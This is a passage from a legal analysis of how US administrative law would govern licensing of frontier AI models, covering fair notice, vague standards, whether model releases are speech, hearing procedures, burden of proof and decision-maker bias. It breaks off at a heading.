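Even under a clear enough statute, a penalty can be unfair if the agency changes its policy. In 2001, the FCC published guidance under which brief, isolated indecency on television usually counted in a broadcaster's favor. Cher and Nicole Richie then swore at two award shows on Fox, and ABC showed about seven seconds of nudity in *NYPD Blue*. In 2004, the FCC decided in another case that a single expletive could be indecent, and it applied the new policy to the earlier broadcasts.

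The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the FCC had given adequate reasons for the new policy. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, Justice Kennedy (2012) nevertheless set the orders aside because neither network had fair notice when the programs aired. The government cited a 1960 statement that televised nudity might raise a serious question. Kennedy found the statement too isolated and ambiguous to support fines of nearly $1.24 million on ABC and its affiliates, especially since FCC staff had once described 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief".

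The FCC had not fined Fox and had promised not to use the finding against it. This did not defeat Fox's challenge, because the statute let the FCC count past offenses when setting later fines, and the finding could harm Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. An AI developer could similarly challenge a formal finding that it had breached its license, even if the agency waived the fine.

Fair notice can also be missing when an agency has never changed its policy. General Electric drained old transformers contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, and rinsed them with a solvent. EPA rules required the company to burn the dirty solvent. In 1987, the company started distilling the solvent first, which let it burn the contaminated tenth immediately and reuse the rest. The EPA read its rules as requiring the company to burn all the solvent immediately, and fined it $25,000.

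In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Tatel (1995) accepted the EPA's reading of its rules but threw out the fine. He asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the EPA's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's public statements, and concluded that General Electric could not have. An EPA regional office had told another company that distillation needed no further approval, and the EPA's lawyers and appeals board relied on the wrong subsection.

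Courts no longer accept an agency's reading of its own rules as readily as Tatel did. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), they defer only if a rule is genuinely ambiguous after they have used all the ordinary tools of interpretation. A developer might therefore win on what the rule means and never need the fair notice argument. If it loses on that question, it can still contest the penalty for lack of fair notice.

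Unclear rules also hurt the agency. *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity* (Mintz, 2016) argues that courts have rejected too many EPA regulations for lack of fair notice, and that ambiguity weakens EPA staff in settlement negotiations.

### Refusing an application or a renewal

Fair notice also applies when an agency rejects an application for breaking an unclear rule, even though the applicant may not face a finding of wrongdoing, as the broadcasters and General Electric did. In *Satellite Broadcasting v. FCC* (1987), a company filed its application for a microwave radio license in Washington, and the FCC dismissed it because it should have been filed in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. As Tatel recounts, the specific rule did not say where to file, and the other rules gave "baffling and inconsistent" guidance. The D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not cut off the company's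 rights for reading the rules reasonably.

The FCC can still be strict about paperwork. The D.C. Circuit said in *Florida Institute of Technology v. Federal Communications Commission* that courts have consistently upheld the agency's "hard-nosed rules", as long as it gives explicit notice of every requirement.

*Trinity Broadcasting v. FCC* (2000) extended the principle to a refusal to renew. The FCC let broadcasters hold interests in two stations above the usual limit of 12 if those two were "minority-controlled". Paul Crouch, the president of a religious network, used a nonprofit company for the extra stations. Two of the company's three directors belonged to minority groups, but in practice Crouch's network ran it. The FCC had said of a nearly identical rule for low-power stations that a nonprofit qualified if minorities made up most of its board. The FCC also asked about the company's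 finances and bylaws before approving its first station.

Years later, the FCC decided by three votes to two that the rule required actual control by minorities, and it refused to renew the license of the network's Miami station as punishment. In *Trinity Broadcasting of Florida, Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, Tatel (2000) again found the agency's reading reasonable but the penalty unlawful, because the network was entitled to rely on the earlier statements. The rule's general purpose was not enough to give the network fair notice.

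But a company cannot claim surprise when the agency has decided similar cases before. Two new companies, each 85% owned by the satellite broadcaster DISH, claimed discounts for very small businesses in a spectrum auction. According to the Department of Justice (2018), DISH had revenues of $13 billion a year, and the discounts came to more than $3 billion. The FCC refused the discounts because DISH controlled both companies in practice. The D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld the refusal because the FCC had reasonably applied its precedents and had given the companies a chance to fix the problem.

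The first applicants for AI licenses would therefore have the best fair notice claims, since the agency would have no earlier decisions to point to. If the agency rejected the applicant's file as incomplete because it left out the higher cyberattack score, when the instructions asked only for "the score", *Satellite Broadcasting* would give the applicant a good argument. However, the applicant would win only the right to have its application considered. If the agency looked at both scores and concluded that the model was dangerous, fair notice would not entitle the applicant to release it.

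### Licenses without ascertainable standards

One line of cases requires standards even when the agency has not accused the applicant of breaking a rule. Lola Hornsby applied to open a liquor store in Atlanta. She alleged that she met every published requirement, that the city refused her without giving a reason, and that licenses in fact depended on the local aldermen's approval. In *Mrs. Lola Hornsby, Appellant, v. Ivan Allen*, Tuttle (1964) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that if the city had no ascertainable standards by which an applicant could try to qualify, the trial court must bar it from denying licenses until it adopted some.

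Judge Warren Jones dissented, partly because he feared a flood of applications that the city could not refuse. His objection would be much more serious for frontier AI. A judge who found that the agency had no standards would probably order it to adopt some and reconsider, and would be very reluctant to stop it from refusing dangerous models in the meantime.

The Fifth Circuit soon made its *Hornsby* decision easier to satisfy. It applied the decision in *Donald W. Barnes, Appellant, v. B. F. Merritt, Jr* (1967), where the applicant alleged that no standards existed. A year later it ruled against a bowling alley that wanted a liquor license for a nightclub. The ordinance required Atlanta to consider the "public interest and welfare", including the location's traffic and neighborhood, but did not mention bowling alleys. In *Atlanta Bowling Center, Inc. And Elizabeth Lane Johnston v. Ivan Allen,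 Jr*, Judge Brown (1968) thought the owners should have anticipated an objection to a nightclub in a place full of teenagers.

Courts outside the Fifth Circuit, including a federal court in Nebraska, have cited its later decision in this line, *Block v. Thompson* (1973), but Brown acknowledged that the Sixth Circuit had criticized *Hornsby*. The Seventh Circuit takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Scott v. Village of Kewaskum*, Easterbrook (1986) considered a Wisconsin law that let villages license liquor sellers "as they deem proper". He held that because the law gave nobody a right to a license, the applicants had no property for the Due Process Clause to protect, and the village did not have to give reasons.

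On this reasoning, a vaguer criterion leaves the applicant with fewer rights, which seems perverse. Easterbrook wrote that a state could not require a license for every business, let officials grant licenses as they saw fit, and then deny applicants a hearing. He thought liquor was different because a state may ban its sale entirely. An AI developer would argue that publishing software is an ordinary business, and the government would compare frontier models to guns and liquor. *Hornsby* is therefore a weak basis for a challenge in most courts, and even in the Fifth Circuit a public-interest criterion with a few stated factors would probably survive one.

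### Licenses to speak

Wording that is definite enough for liquor licensing can be far too vague for film licensing. The city of Marshall, Texas, let a board of censors ban any film it considered "prejudicial to the best interests of the people of said City". In *Gelling v. Texas* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film without the board's permission. The ordinance was not much vaguer than the "public interest and welfare" standard under which the bowling alley lost.

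*Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) explains why speech gets this treatment. Lakewood, Ohio, required an annual permit for newspaper racks on public property, and the mayor could refuse one or attach any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court ruled for the *Plain Dealer* by four votes to three, although the newspaper had never applied for a permit. Justice Brennan reasoned that a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of him, and that if the mayor has no definite standards to follow, a court can hardly tell a legitimate refusal from a punishment for criticism.

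Brennan would not presume that the mayor would act in good faith. The limits on the mayor's power had to be in the law, in a binding interpretation or in well-established practice. But Brennan confined the rule to licenses closely connected with expression. It does not apply to building codes in general, even though a city could abuse its power over building permits to punish a newspaper.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the problem was delay. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Court reversed his conviction because an exhibitor could wait a long time for a judge to review a ban. It required three safeguards:

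1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law does not protect it.
2. Any ban before the court rules must be brief.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, which delays most legal challenges and leaves the developer to bring them, would be hard to defend if *Freedman* applied. But *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) limited *Freedman* to licenses that depend on what the speaker says. Other permit laws, such as those for large events in a park, must set adequate standards and provide access to a court, but they need not require the government to start the lawsuit.

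### Whether releasing a model is speech

Courts first faced a version of this question in the 1990s, when the government required export licenses for encryption software. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. A federal judge upheld the department's decision in 1996, reasoning that the government was concerned with what the software did, not with any idea it expressed.

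Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, won before a Ninth Circuit panel in 1999. The panel held that source code was speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme gave officials unlimited discretion without *Freedman*'s safeguards. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

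The most influential compromise came in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict what the code does when a computer runs it. The restriction had to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, a test that is easier to meet than the usual one for censorship.

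Model weights fit these cases awkwardly because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them, as a programmer can from source code. Developers can answer that researchers study published weights to see how a model works, and that the First Amendment protects many things that need a machine to interpret, such as a film on a disk. Keeping a model on the developer's servers and selling access looks more like running a service than publishing.

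The argument for protecting outputs is stronger in some ways, because they are ordinary words. Users have a right to receive information, and developers make deliberate choices about what their models will say. But no one at the company chooses or even sees a particular answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Barrett left open whether a platform expresses anything of its own when it leaves removal decisions to an AI system.

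People who use AI to make their own statements have a much easier case. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law on deceptive AI-made election content. That ruling protects a person who publishes a video, but it does not settle whether a company needs permission to release the software used to make it.

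The answer will probably depend on what the agency tests. A license based on whether a model can break into computers regulates what the model does, so a court would likely follow *Corley*. The applicant's biology result is harder because the testers extracted text, and the agency would be objecting to the information in that text. The government has a strong interest in preventing models from helping people make weapons, but a court might require tighter standards and faster review. If the agency refused a license because of a model's political answers, the full rule against censorship should apply.

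### A safeguard published last month

Suppose a developer's license requires it to maintain "state-of-the-art safeguards". On 1 May, university researchers publish a filter that detects people who extract dangerous information in small pieces over several days. On 1 June, somebody extracts part of a weapons recipe from the developer's model in this way. The new filter would have stopped it. The agency fines the developer $5 million and refuses to renew its license in September.

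The condition is probably valid, because a developer with no safeguards, or with ones that everyone else abandoned years ago, would clearly break it. But "state-of-the-art" could mean the best method anyone has published, the best that other companies have tested, or the best in common use. If the agency had not said which, the developer could not have known with ascertainable certainty that it had a month to adopt a new research result. A court should set aside both the fine and the finding of a violation, so that the agency could not use the finding to increase a later fine.

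The result would change if the agency had ordered the developer in writing on 10 May to install the filter by 25 May. Judge Tatel accepted that an agency can give notice by contacting a company before a violation. A letter suggesting that the filter "may be required" would be much weaker notice. The EPA sent General Electric a similar letter, and the court held that it was not enough.

Whether the refusal to renew is lawful depends on the reason for it. If the agency refused because the developer broke the condition in June, the refusal is a punishment, and under *Trinity* it should be struck down along with the fine. If the agency refused because the model is still unsafe in September without the filter, it is applying its standard to present facts, and the developer has known since at least June that the filter matters. The agency should still tell the developer to install the filter before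 refusing renewal, but the developer can lose its license if it declines.

The agency can defend its decision in court only on the grounds it gave when it decided. In *Trinity*, the court rejected the FCC's argument that the network had actually known about the rule, because the FCC had not relied on that knowledge in its decision. A lack of fair notice would not prevent the agency from ordering the filter installed immediately. As Judge Tatel wrote in *General Electric*, that case would have been over if the EPA had merely required compliance.

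### Notice under the four wordings

| Wording | Void for vagueness? | Fair notice before a penalty | If the license restricts speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Public interest | Probably not, if the statute has a clear purpose | Poor without detailed rules | Almost certainly invalid |
| (B) Adequate protection | No | Depends on published rules and past decisions | Doubtful without binding standards |
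| (C) Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Probably not | Poor, because developers cannot predict the weighing | Probably invalid |
| (D) Fixed numerical test | No | Good, if the testing conditions are fixed too | Best chance of surviving |

The balancing test (C) has a particular problem if releasing a model is speech, because an official weighing the benefits would have to decide how valuable the speech is. That is close to what the censors in Texas did. The adequate-protection wording (B) at least keeps the official focused on danger.

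### Ways to ask in advance

The simplest remedy for an unclear standard is to let developers ask what it means. In *Hoffman Estates*, the village had a procedure for requesting an official interpretation, and Flipside sued without using it. The Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation partly because businesses may be able to clarify a rule this way.

The advisory opinions used in federal election law are a good model for AI licensing. Anyone may ask the Federal Election Commission whether a planned activity is legal, and the commission normally has 60 days to answer. A person who relies on the opinion in good faith is safe from penalties, and so is anyone else whose activity is materially the same. An AI agency would need to answer faster and remove trade secrets before publishing its opinions. But the protection for other companies is worth copying because it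 stops one developer from getting private advice that its rivals never see.

A safe harbor would settle most of the dispute over the new filter. The statute could provide that a developer meets the "state-of-the-art" condition if it uses every safeguard on the agency's published list and installs each addition within, say, 30 days. If the agency added the filter on 10 May, it could not fine a developer for lacking it before 9 June. Developers might do no more than the list requires, so the safe harbor should protect them from fines but not from orders to fix newly discovered dangers.

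Pre-application meetings are quicker, and the applicant could have used one to ask which cyberattack score counts. But oral advice is easy to dispute later, as the e-cigarette companies learned after officials told them no specific studies were required. Courts rarely hold the government to its staff's mistaken statements, although such statements can help show that a company lacked fair notice. The agency should therefore confirm its answers in writing and state which of them bind it. A developer that received a clear written answer could also no longer claim that it did not know.

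## Hearings and the burden of proof for a first-time applicant

Even when the criteria are clear, the agency must still decide whether a particular model meets them. The applicant would want to see the evaluators' findings and respond to them before that decision, but it may have no right to do so. If the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses.

### When a license is property

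*Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) is the leading Supreme Court case on when a government benefit counts as property under the Due Process Clause. A Wisconsin state university hired David Roth to teach political science for one academic year, then declined to rehire him and gave no reason. He alleged that it was punishing him for criticizing the administration.

Justice Stewart wrote that Roth needed a claim of entitlement based on something like a statute, a rule or a contract. Roth's appointment ended on 30 June 1969, and no law set standards for rehiring, so he had no property interest in a second year and no right to a hearing. Stewart considered the nature of Roth's interest, not how much the job mattered to him. By the same reasoning, spending billions of dollars on training does not give a developer a property interest in a license.

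The law normally lets an agency take away a company's existing license only for stated reasons, but new applicants often have no comparable protection. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court said that a benefit is not an entitlement if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Court noted that it had never held that applicants for a benefit, as opposed to people already receiving it, have a property interest in it. If each frontier model needs its own license, even an established developer might have to start again as an applicant each time.

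A footnote in *Roth* gives applicants some support. In it, the Supreme Court discussed *Goldsmith v. Board of Tax Appeals* (1926), in which a federal board had published rules on who could practice before it but kept discretion to refuse anyone. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the eligibility rules gave an applicant a claim protected by due process, and that the board could use its discretion only after a fair investigation, notice and a chance to answer. The Court decided *Goldsmith* on other grounds, so these remarks are not binding.

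An applicant has a much stronger claim if the statute says the agency "shall grant" a license after making certain findings than if it says the agency "may" grant one. But the strength of the claim also depends on the required findings, and any of the four wordings can follow "shall grant if". Under the fixed test (D), the agency has nothing left to decide once a model has passing scores, so the developer's claim is about as strong as an applicant's can be. Under the public-interest wording (A), the agency must still judge what the public interest requires, so "shall" strengthens the claim only a little.

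The adequate-protection wording (B) is harder to classify. In *Board of Pardons v. Allen* (1987), Montana's parole board had to release a prisoner if it thought there was a reasonable probability that release would not harm the community. The Supreme Court held that this mandatory wording created a protected interest, even though the board had to use a lot of judgment. But parole concerns liberty, and some courts have been stricter about permits. In *RRI Realty v. Southampton* (1989), a building permit case, the Second Circuit asked whether officials had discretion to refuse, not how likely they were to approve. An applicant under the adequate-protection wording could reasonably expect some courts to find a protected interest and others to find none.

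The reasons for a denial can also affect whether an applicant is owed a hearing. Stewart wrote that *Roth* would have been a different case if the university had accused Roth of dishonesty or barred him from every other state university. If an agency refused a license because the developer had cheated on its tests, it would probably have to let the developer answer the accusation, even if the developer had no property interest in the license.

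### What due process would add

If the applicant does have a property interest, a court would use the test in the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure is due. The government stopped Eldridge's disability benefits in 1972, after reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. He had received a letter giving the reasons and had replied in writing, but he could not get an oral hearing until after the payments stopped. The test has three factors:

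- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far further safeguards would reduce it; and
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court accepted that he might wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, but he would receive full back payments if he won. His case also turned mainly on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing. (Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family was sleeping in one bed.)

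The AI applicant's interest is commercial, and waiting will not cause a large company serious hardship. But no one will compensate it for a late release, and the APA does not let a court award damages for the delay.

Test scores and logs carry a risk of error much like that of X-rays, and a written exchange would resolve most disputes about them. But the Court trusted the medical evidence partly because it consisted of "routine, standard, and unbiased" reports. Frontier AI evaluations are not yet routine or standard, and the experts who read the extracted laboratory procedure disagree about what it means. Showing the applicant the evaluators' report before the decision is the safeguard most likely to catch an error, and it would impose little burden.

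The government's interest is weaker than it was in *Mathews*. About 3.7 million people were receiving disability benefits then, so a right to a prior hearing could have been very expensive. An AI agency might receive a few dozen applications a year, and it would not have to let anyone use the model during the hearing. The main burden would be on the time of its evaluators, who would be in short supply.

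A court would therefore probably require the agency to send the applicant its evidence and tentative reasons, accept a written reply, and perhaps let the experts discuss the disputed points at a short meeting. It would probably not require a trial. Classified evidence would make this exchange harder. The one-line denial letter would fail unless the agency had already given its reasons and heard the applicant's answer.

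### When "hearing" means a trial

If the licensing statute calls for formal adjudication, three sections of the APA set the procedure:

- Section 554 requires notice of the facts and law at issue, and generally keeps staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it.
- Section 556 covers the presiding officer, the evidence and the burden of proof. It allows whatever cross-examination is "required for a full and true disclosure of the facts", and confines the decision to the hearing record.
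- Section 557 requires findings and reasons on every material issue, and forbids interested outsiders to lobby the decision-makers privately.

Sections 554, 556 and 557 all make exceptions for a first license. The separation of staff in section 554 does not apply. Under section 556, the agency may take evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party, and under section 557, a senior employee may recommend the decision in place of the officer who heard the case. A formal hearing on a first license can therefore look much less like a trial than a hearing on a penalty does.

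Section 558(c), which deals with licensing, does not create a right to a formal hearing. Section 554's formal hearing requirements apply when a statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Many statutes mention a "hearing" or a "public hearing" but leave out "on the record", and courts have disagreed about whether Congress meant those statutes to require a formal hearing.

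In the First Circuit's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), an electricity company wanted to discharge heated water from its planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The Clean Water Act required an "opportunity for public hearing" before the EPA could allow this. Chief Judge Frank Coffin held that the hearing had to be formal because the EPA was deciding disputed facts about one applicant. If the EPA could go outside the hearing record, it might rely on evidence that a court would never see. He presumed that a hearing in an adjudication must be on the record unless the statute indicates otherwise.

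The D.C. Circuit took the opposite approach in *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA* (1989), a case about hearings on hazardous waste. It found the words "public hearing" ambiguous and, under *Chevron*, accepted the EPA's choice of informal procedures as reasonable.

The First Circuit then changed its position in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006), which concerned the same words of the Clean Water Act. The EPA had abolished formal permit hearings in 2000, and a Massachusetts power plant wanted one. Judge Bruce Selya reasoned that *Seacoast* had chosen the best reading of an unclear phrase, not the only possible one, so it had to yield to the EPA's reasonable reading. He did not "disparage the soundness" of *Seacoast*. The Ninth Circuit had reached the same result as *Seacoast* in 1977, and Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative Procedure & Practice* lists that decision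 as formally still in effect.

*Loper Bright* removed the basis for the two later decisions, because courts must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. *Seacoast* is the First Circuit's considered view of that reading. The Supreme Court said it was not calling into question earlier holdings that relied on *Chevron*, so the EPA's informal hearings are probably safe, but a new AI statute would not have that protection.

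An applicant who wanted a formal hearing under such a statute could cite *Seacoast* and the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA, which Coffin quoted. The manual assumed that a hearing requirement in an adjudication ordinarily implies a decision based on the evidence at the hearing, and courts give some weight to interpretations written so soon after a statute passed. The agency would answer that Congress has had decades to learn the effect of the phrase "on the record" and would have used it if it wanted a formal hearing. Either side could win, but Congress could avoid the dispute by using the phrase or by stating that sections 556 and 557 do not apply.

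### Nuclear and radio hearings

Nuclear licensing shows how long formal hearings can take. Section 2239 of title 42 gives "any person whose interest may be affected" a hearing on request before the NRC grants a license. For decades the NRC and its predecessor ran these hearings much like federal trials. Some lasted seven years, according to the First Circuit's decision in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States* (2004).

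In 2004 the NRC adopted shorter procedures for most reactor cases. The parties must disclose their documents and expert reports, but they cannot demand evidence from each other as they would in a lawsuit. The hearing officer normally questions the witnesses, and a party that wants to cross-examine one must submit a plan and show that cross-examination is needed for an adequate record. The full procedures remain available when a case depends on an eyewitness's credibility or on someone's motives. The First Circuit held that the new rules met the APA's requirements even for formal hearings, so it did not have to decide whether section 2239 requires formal hearings, a question courts had avoided for years.

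Under section 309 of title 47, the FCC usually has to hear a radio applicant before denying its application. It grants an application without a hearing if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest and no "substantial and material question of fact" remains. If such a question remains, or if the FCC cannot make the finding for any other reason, it must tell the applicant why and schedule a full hearing.

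The radio model seems better for frontier AI. If the applicant argues that "the score" in the agency's rules means the lower of its two cyberattack scores, lawyers can argue that question of interpretation on paper. Whether the extracted laboratory procedure adds anything to a textbook is a factual question that might decide the case, so it deserves a hearing. The applicant would have to identify the dispute precisely, since courts let agencies refuse pointless hearings. In *Costle v. Pacific Legal Foundation*, the Supreme Court let the EPA refuse an adjudicatory hearing on extending a permit because the request raised no material factual issue.

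### The burden of proof

Section 556(d) places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court interpreted this burden as a duty to persuade, not just a duty to produce some evidence. The Court held that a Labor Department rule violated section 556(d) by letting coal miners who claimed benefits for lung disease win when the evidence was evenly balanced, because a party with the burden of persuasion loses a tie.

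In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that section 556(d) requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning proof that a fact is more likely true than not. The SEC had barred a mutual fund manager from parts of the industry, and he had argued that it needed "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud.

In a formal hearing, section 556(d) puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an order, so a license applicant must show that it probably meets the criterion. Section 556(d) does not apply to informal proceedings, but the applicant would likely bear the same burden there. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute about a disabled child's schooling, the statute did not assign the burden, so the Supreme Court followed the usual default and put it on the party seeking relief.

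Suppose a version of the fixed test (D) allows release if a model succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts at a named cyberattack "under realistic conditions". The applicant's model succeeds in 4% of attempts in the plain setup and 16% with added tools. The experts disagree about which setup is realistic, and the agency finds each view equally likely, so the probability that the model passes is 50%. The agency must then deny the license if the applicant has the burden of proof, and grant it if the agency has the burden.

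More generally, let $p$ be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model meets the criterion, and let $s$ be the probability that the standard of proof demands. The agency grants the license when

$$p > s \quad \text{(burden on the applicant)}, \qquad p \geq 1 - s \quad \text{(burden on the agency)}.$$

For a preponderance, $s$ is 50%. Courts do not put a number on "clear and convincing" evidence, but 75% will do as an illustration.

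| Probability that the model passes | Applicant's burden, preponderance | Agency's burden, preponderance | Applicant's burden, clear and convincing | Agency's burden, clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 40% | Deny | Deny | Deny | Grant |
| 50% | Deny | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| 60% | Grant | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| 80% | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant |

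The burden of proof formally matters only in an exact tie under a preponderance standard, but under the higher standard it decides every case where the probability that the disputed claim is true lies between 25% and 75%. Many AI evaluations are likely to fall in that range.

The standard of proof sets how sure the agency must be of a fact, while the criterion sets how safe the model must be. Suppose the applicant shows a 60% chance that nobody can get past its safeguards. It would win if the statute required only that nobody can get past them, but it would probably lose under the adequate-protection wording (B), because a 40% chance of failure is hard to reconcile with "reasonable assurance". Congress can guard against catastrophes more precisely through the criterion than by raising the standard of proof.

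The burden of proof also determines who must fill gaps in the evidence. In *Seacoast*, the record contained little about how local sea life would cope with the temperature changes. EPA scientists reviewing the case wrote that the scientific literature had plenty of information, and the EPA's head relied on them to approve the plant. The First Circuit objected that the staff had in effect made up for the company's failure to prove its case. An AI agency in a formal hearing could not use studies outside the record to approve a weak application or reject a strong one.

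There is a good case for giving applicants the burden of proof, since the developer knows its model best and can run more tests. But nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. If the agency can always ask for one more test, applicants can never meet the burden, so the statute or a rule should specify what evidence is enough.

### Suspending an existing license

An agency that suspends a license is the proponent of the order and normally has the burden of proof. In the example with the 4% and 16% scores, a licensed company would therefore keep its license, while a newcomer with an identical model would be refused one. This favors established developers, though the newcomer has no customers who depend on its model yet.

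Section 558(c) gives license holders two more protections. First, before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the agency must give written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it, unless the violation was willful or "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI agency would often invoke the safety exception, and a court would probably expect it to explain why a few days' warning was too dangerous. Second, if a company applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license stays in force until the agency decides.

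The Constitution also allows suspension before a hearing in an emergency, but the hearing must follow quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, based on the test result. But state law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide, so the trainer could serve his whole suspension before a ruling. The Court held that this violated due process.

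The Court accepted more delay in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), which concerned a bank president suspended after a grand jury indicted him. He could have to wait up to 90 days for a decision, and the Court allowed this because the indictment showed that the suspension was not baseless. An AI agency acting on its own staff's tests would lack that outside confirmation and should decide faster. The 30 days that the July FRONTIER Act allows for a hearing and decision would probably be fast enough.

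### Who decides

In a formal hearing, the presiding officer is usually an administrative law judge, who has some protection from agency pressure. In an informal hearing, the agency can choose almost anyone to preside, so the official hearing the case might also have supervised the evaluators. The applicant would then naturally suspect that this official had already decided.

An applicant could not prove bias merely by showing that the same agency officials investigated and decided its case. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his license. The Supreme Court held that one body may do both. It presumed that the board's members were honest and required the doctor to show a real risk of bias. A financial stake is enough, as in *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), where optometrists in private practice sat on a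 board that could revoke their competitors' licenses. An AI agency that borrowed hearing officers from rival laboratories would create the same conflict of interest.

Public statements can also disqualify an official. The FTC's chairman once gave a speech that appeared to prejudge a pending case about a school's advertising, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970) that he should not have taken part in the case. If a Secretary of Commerce told reporters that an applicant's model would never reach the public, the applicant could make a similar argument.

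Congress used to protect some agencies from political pressure by letting the President fire their commissioners only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for FTC commissioners, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Chief Justice Roberts described the FTC's in-house adjudications as an exercise of executive power. A commission that licensed AI models would almost certainly be exercising the same power, so the President could fire a commissioner because of how the commissioner voted on an application.

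On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which an AI commission would not share. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the *Slaughter* ruling may also affect administrative law judges. It suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. A supermajority rule would make political favors harder to grant, but a divided commission might then be unable to license anyone.

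Other rules could still restrain the White House. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that section 557's ban on private lobbying covered the President and his staff. If that holding survives *Slaughter*, a formal hearing would protect an applicant from private White House lobbying on behalf of its rival, but an informal hearing would do so only if the licensing statute had its own ban. The government would probably argue that a President who may fire the decision-maker may also talk to her.

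### License denials and the right to a jury

A refused applicant might argue that a jury should decide its case. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "Suits at common law", and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. The Court gave the most weight to the remedy, because it regarded civil penalties as a punishment of the kind that courts with juries traditionally imposed. The fraud claim also closely resembled an old common-law one.

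The Court clarified the limits of that ruling in June 2026. The FCC had ordered four telephone companies to pay penalties of roughly $12 million to $80 million each over how they handled customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one because the orders were not binding. A company could refuse to pay, and the government would then have to prove its case from the beginning before a jury.

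Neither case was about licenses, but *Jarkesy* probably does not apply to an ordinary license denial. A denial takes no money and punishes nothing, and common-law courts did not hear suits for permission to release a new technology. The Court also does not require a jury for some matters between the government and private parties, known as public rights. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), it relied on that exception to let an agency cancel, without a jury, a patent it had already granted. Revoking a license as punishment for fraud would be a closer case, though the remedy still would not be money.

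In the earlier example, the agency fined a developer $5 million for a license violation involving a new safety filter and refused to renew its license. The agency could decide the renewal itself, but if a court thought the claim behind the fine resembled a common-law one, such as negligence, the agency would have to offer a jury trial before collecting the fine. Congress could copy the FCC's procedure to be safe, but the communications statute forbids the FCC to hold an unpaid penalty against a company in other proceedings until a court has ordered payment. Under the same rule, an AI agency could not count an unpaid fine against the developer's next application without a court order.

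## Classified and proprietary evidence

An applicant's right to answer the evidence against it is of little use if the agency cannot show it that evidence. Intelligence agencies may hold information about weapons or foreign spies that the applicant has no clearance to see. The application will contain trade secrets that the applicant wants to keep from rivals and the public. Evaluators will want to keep their test questions from every developer, because a score is poor evidence of a model's abilities if the model has trained on the questions. The problem already exists, because the government's cyber benchmark for frontier models is classified.

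### What courts have required

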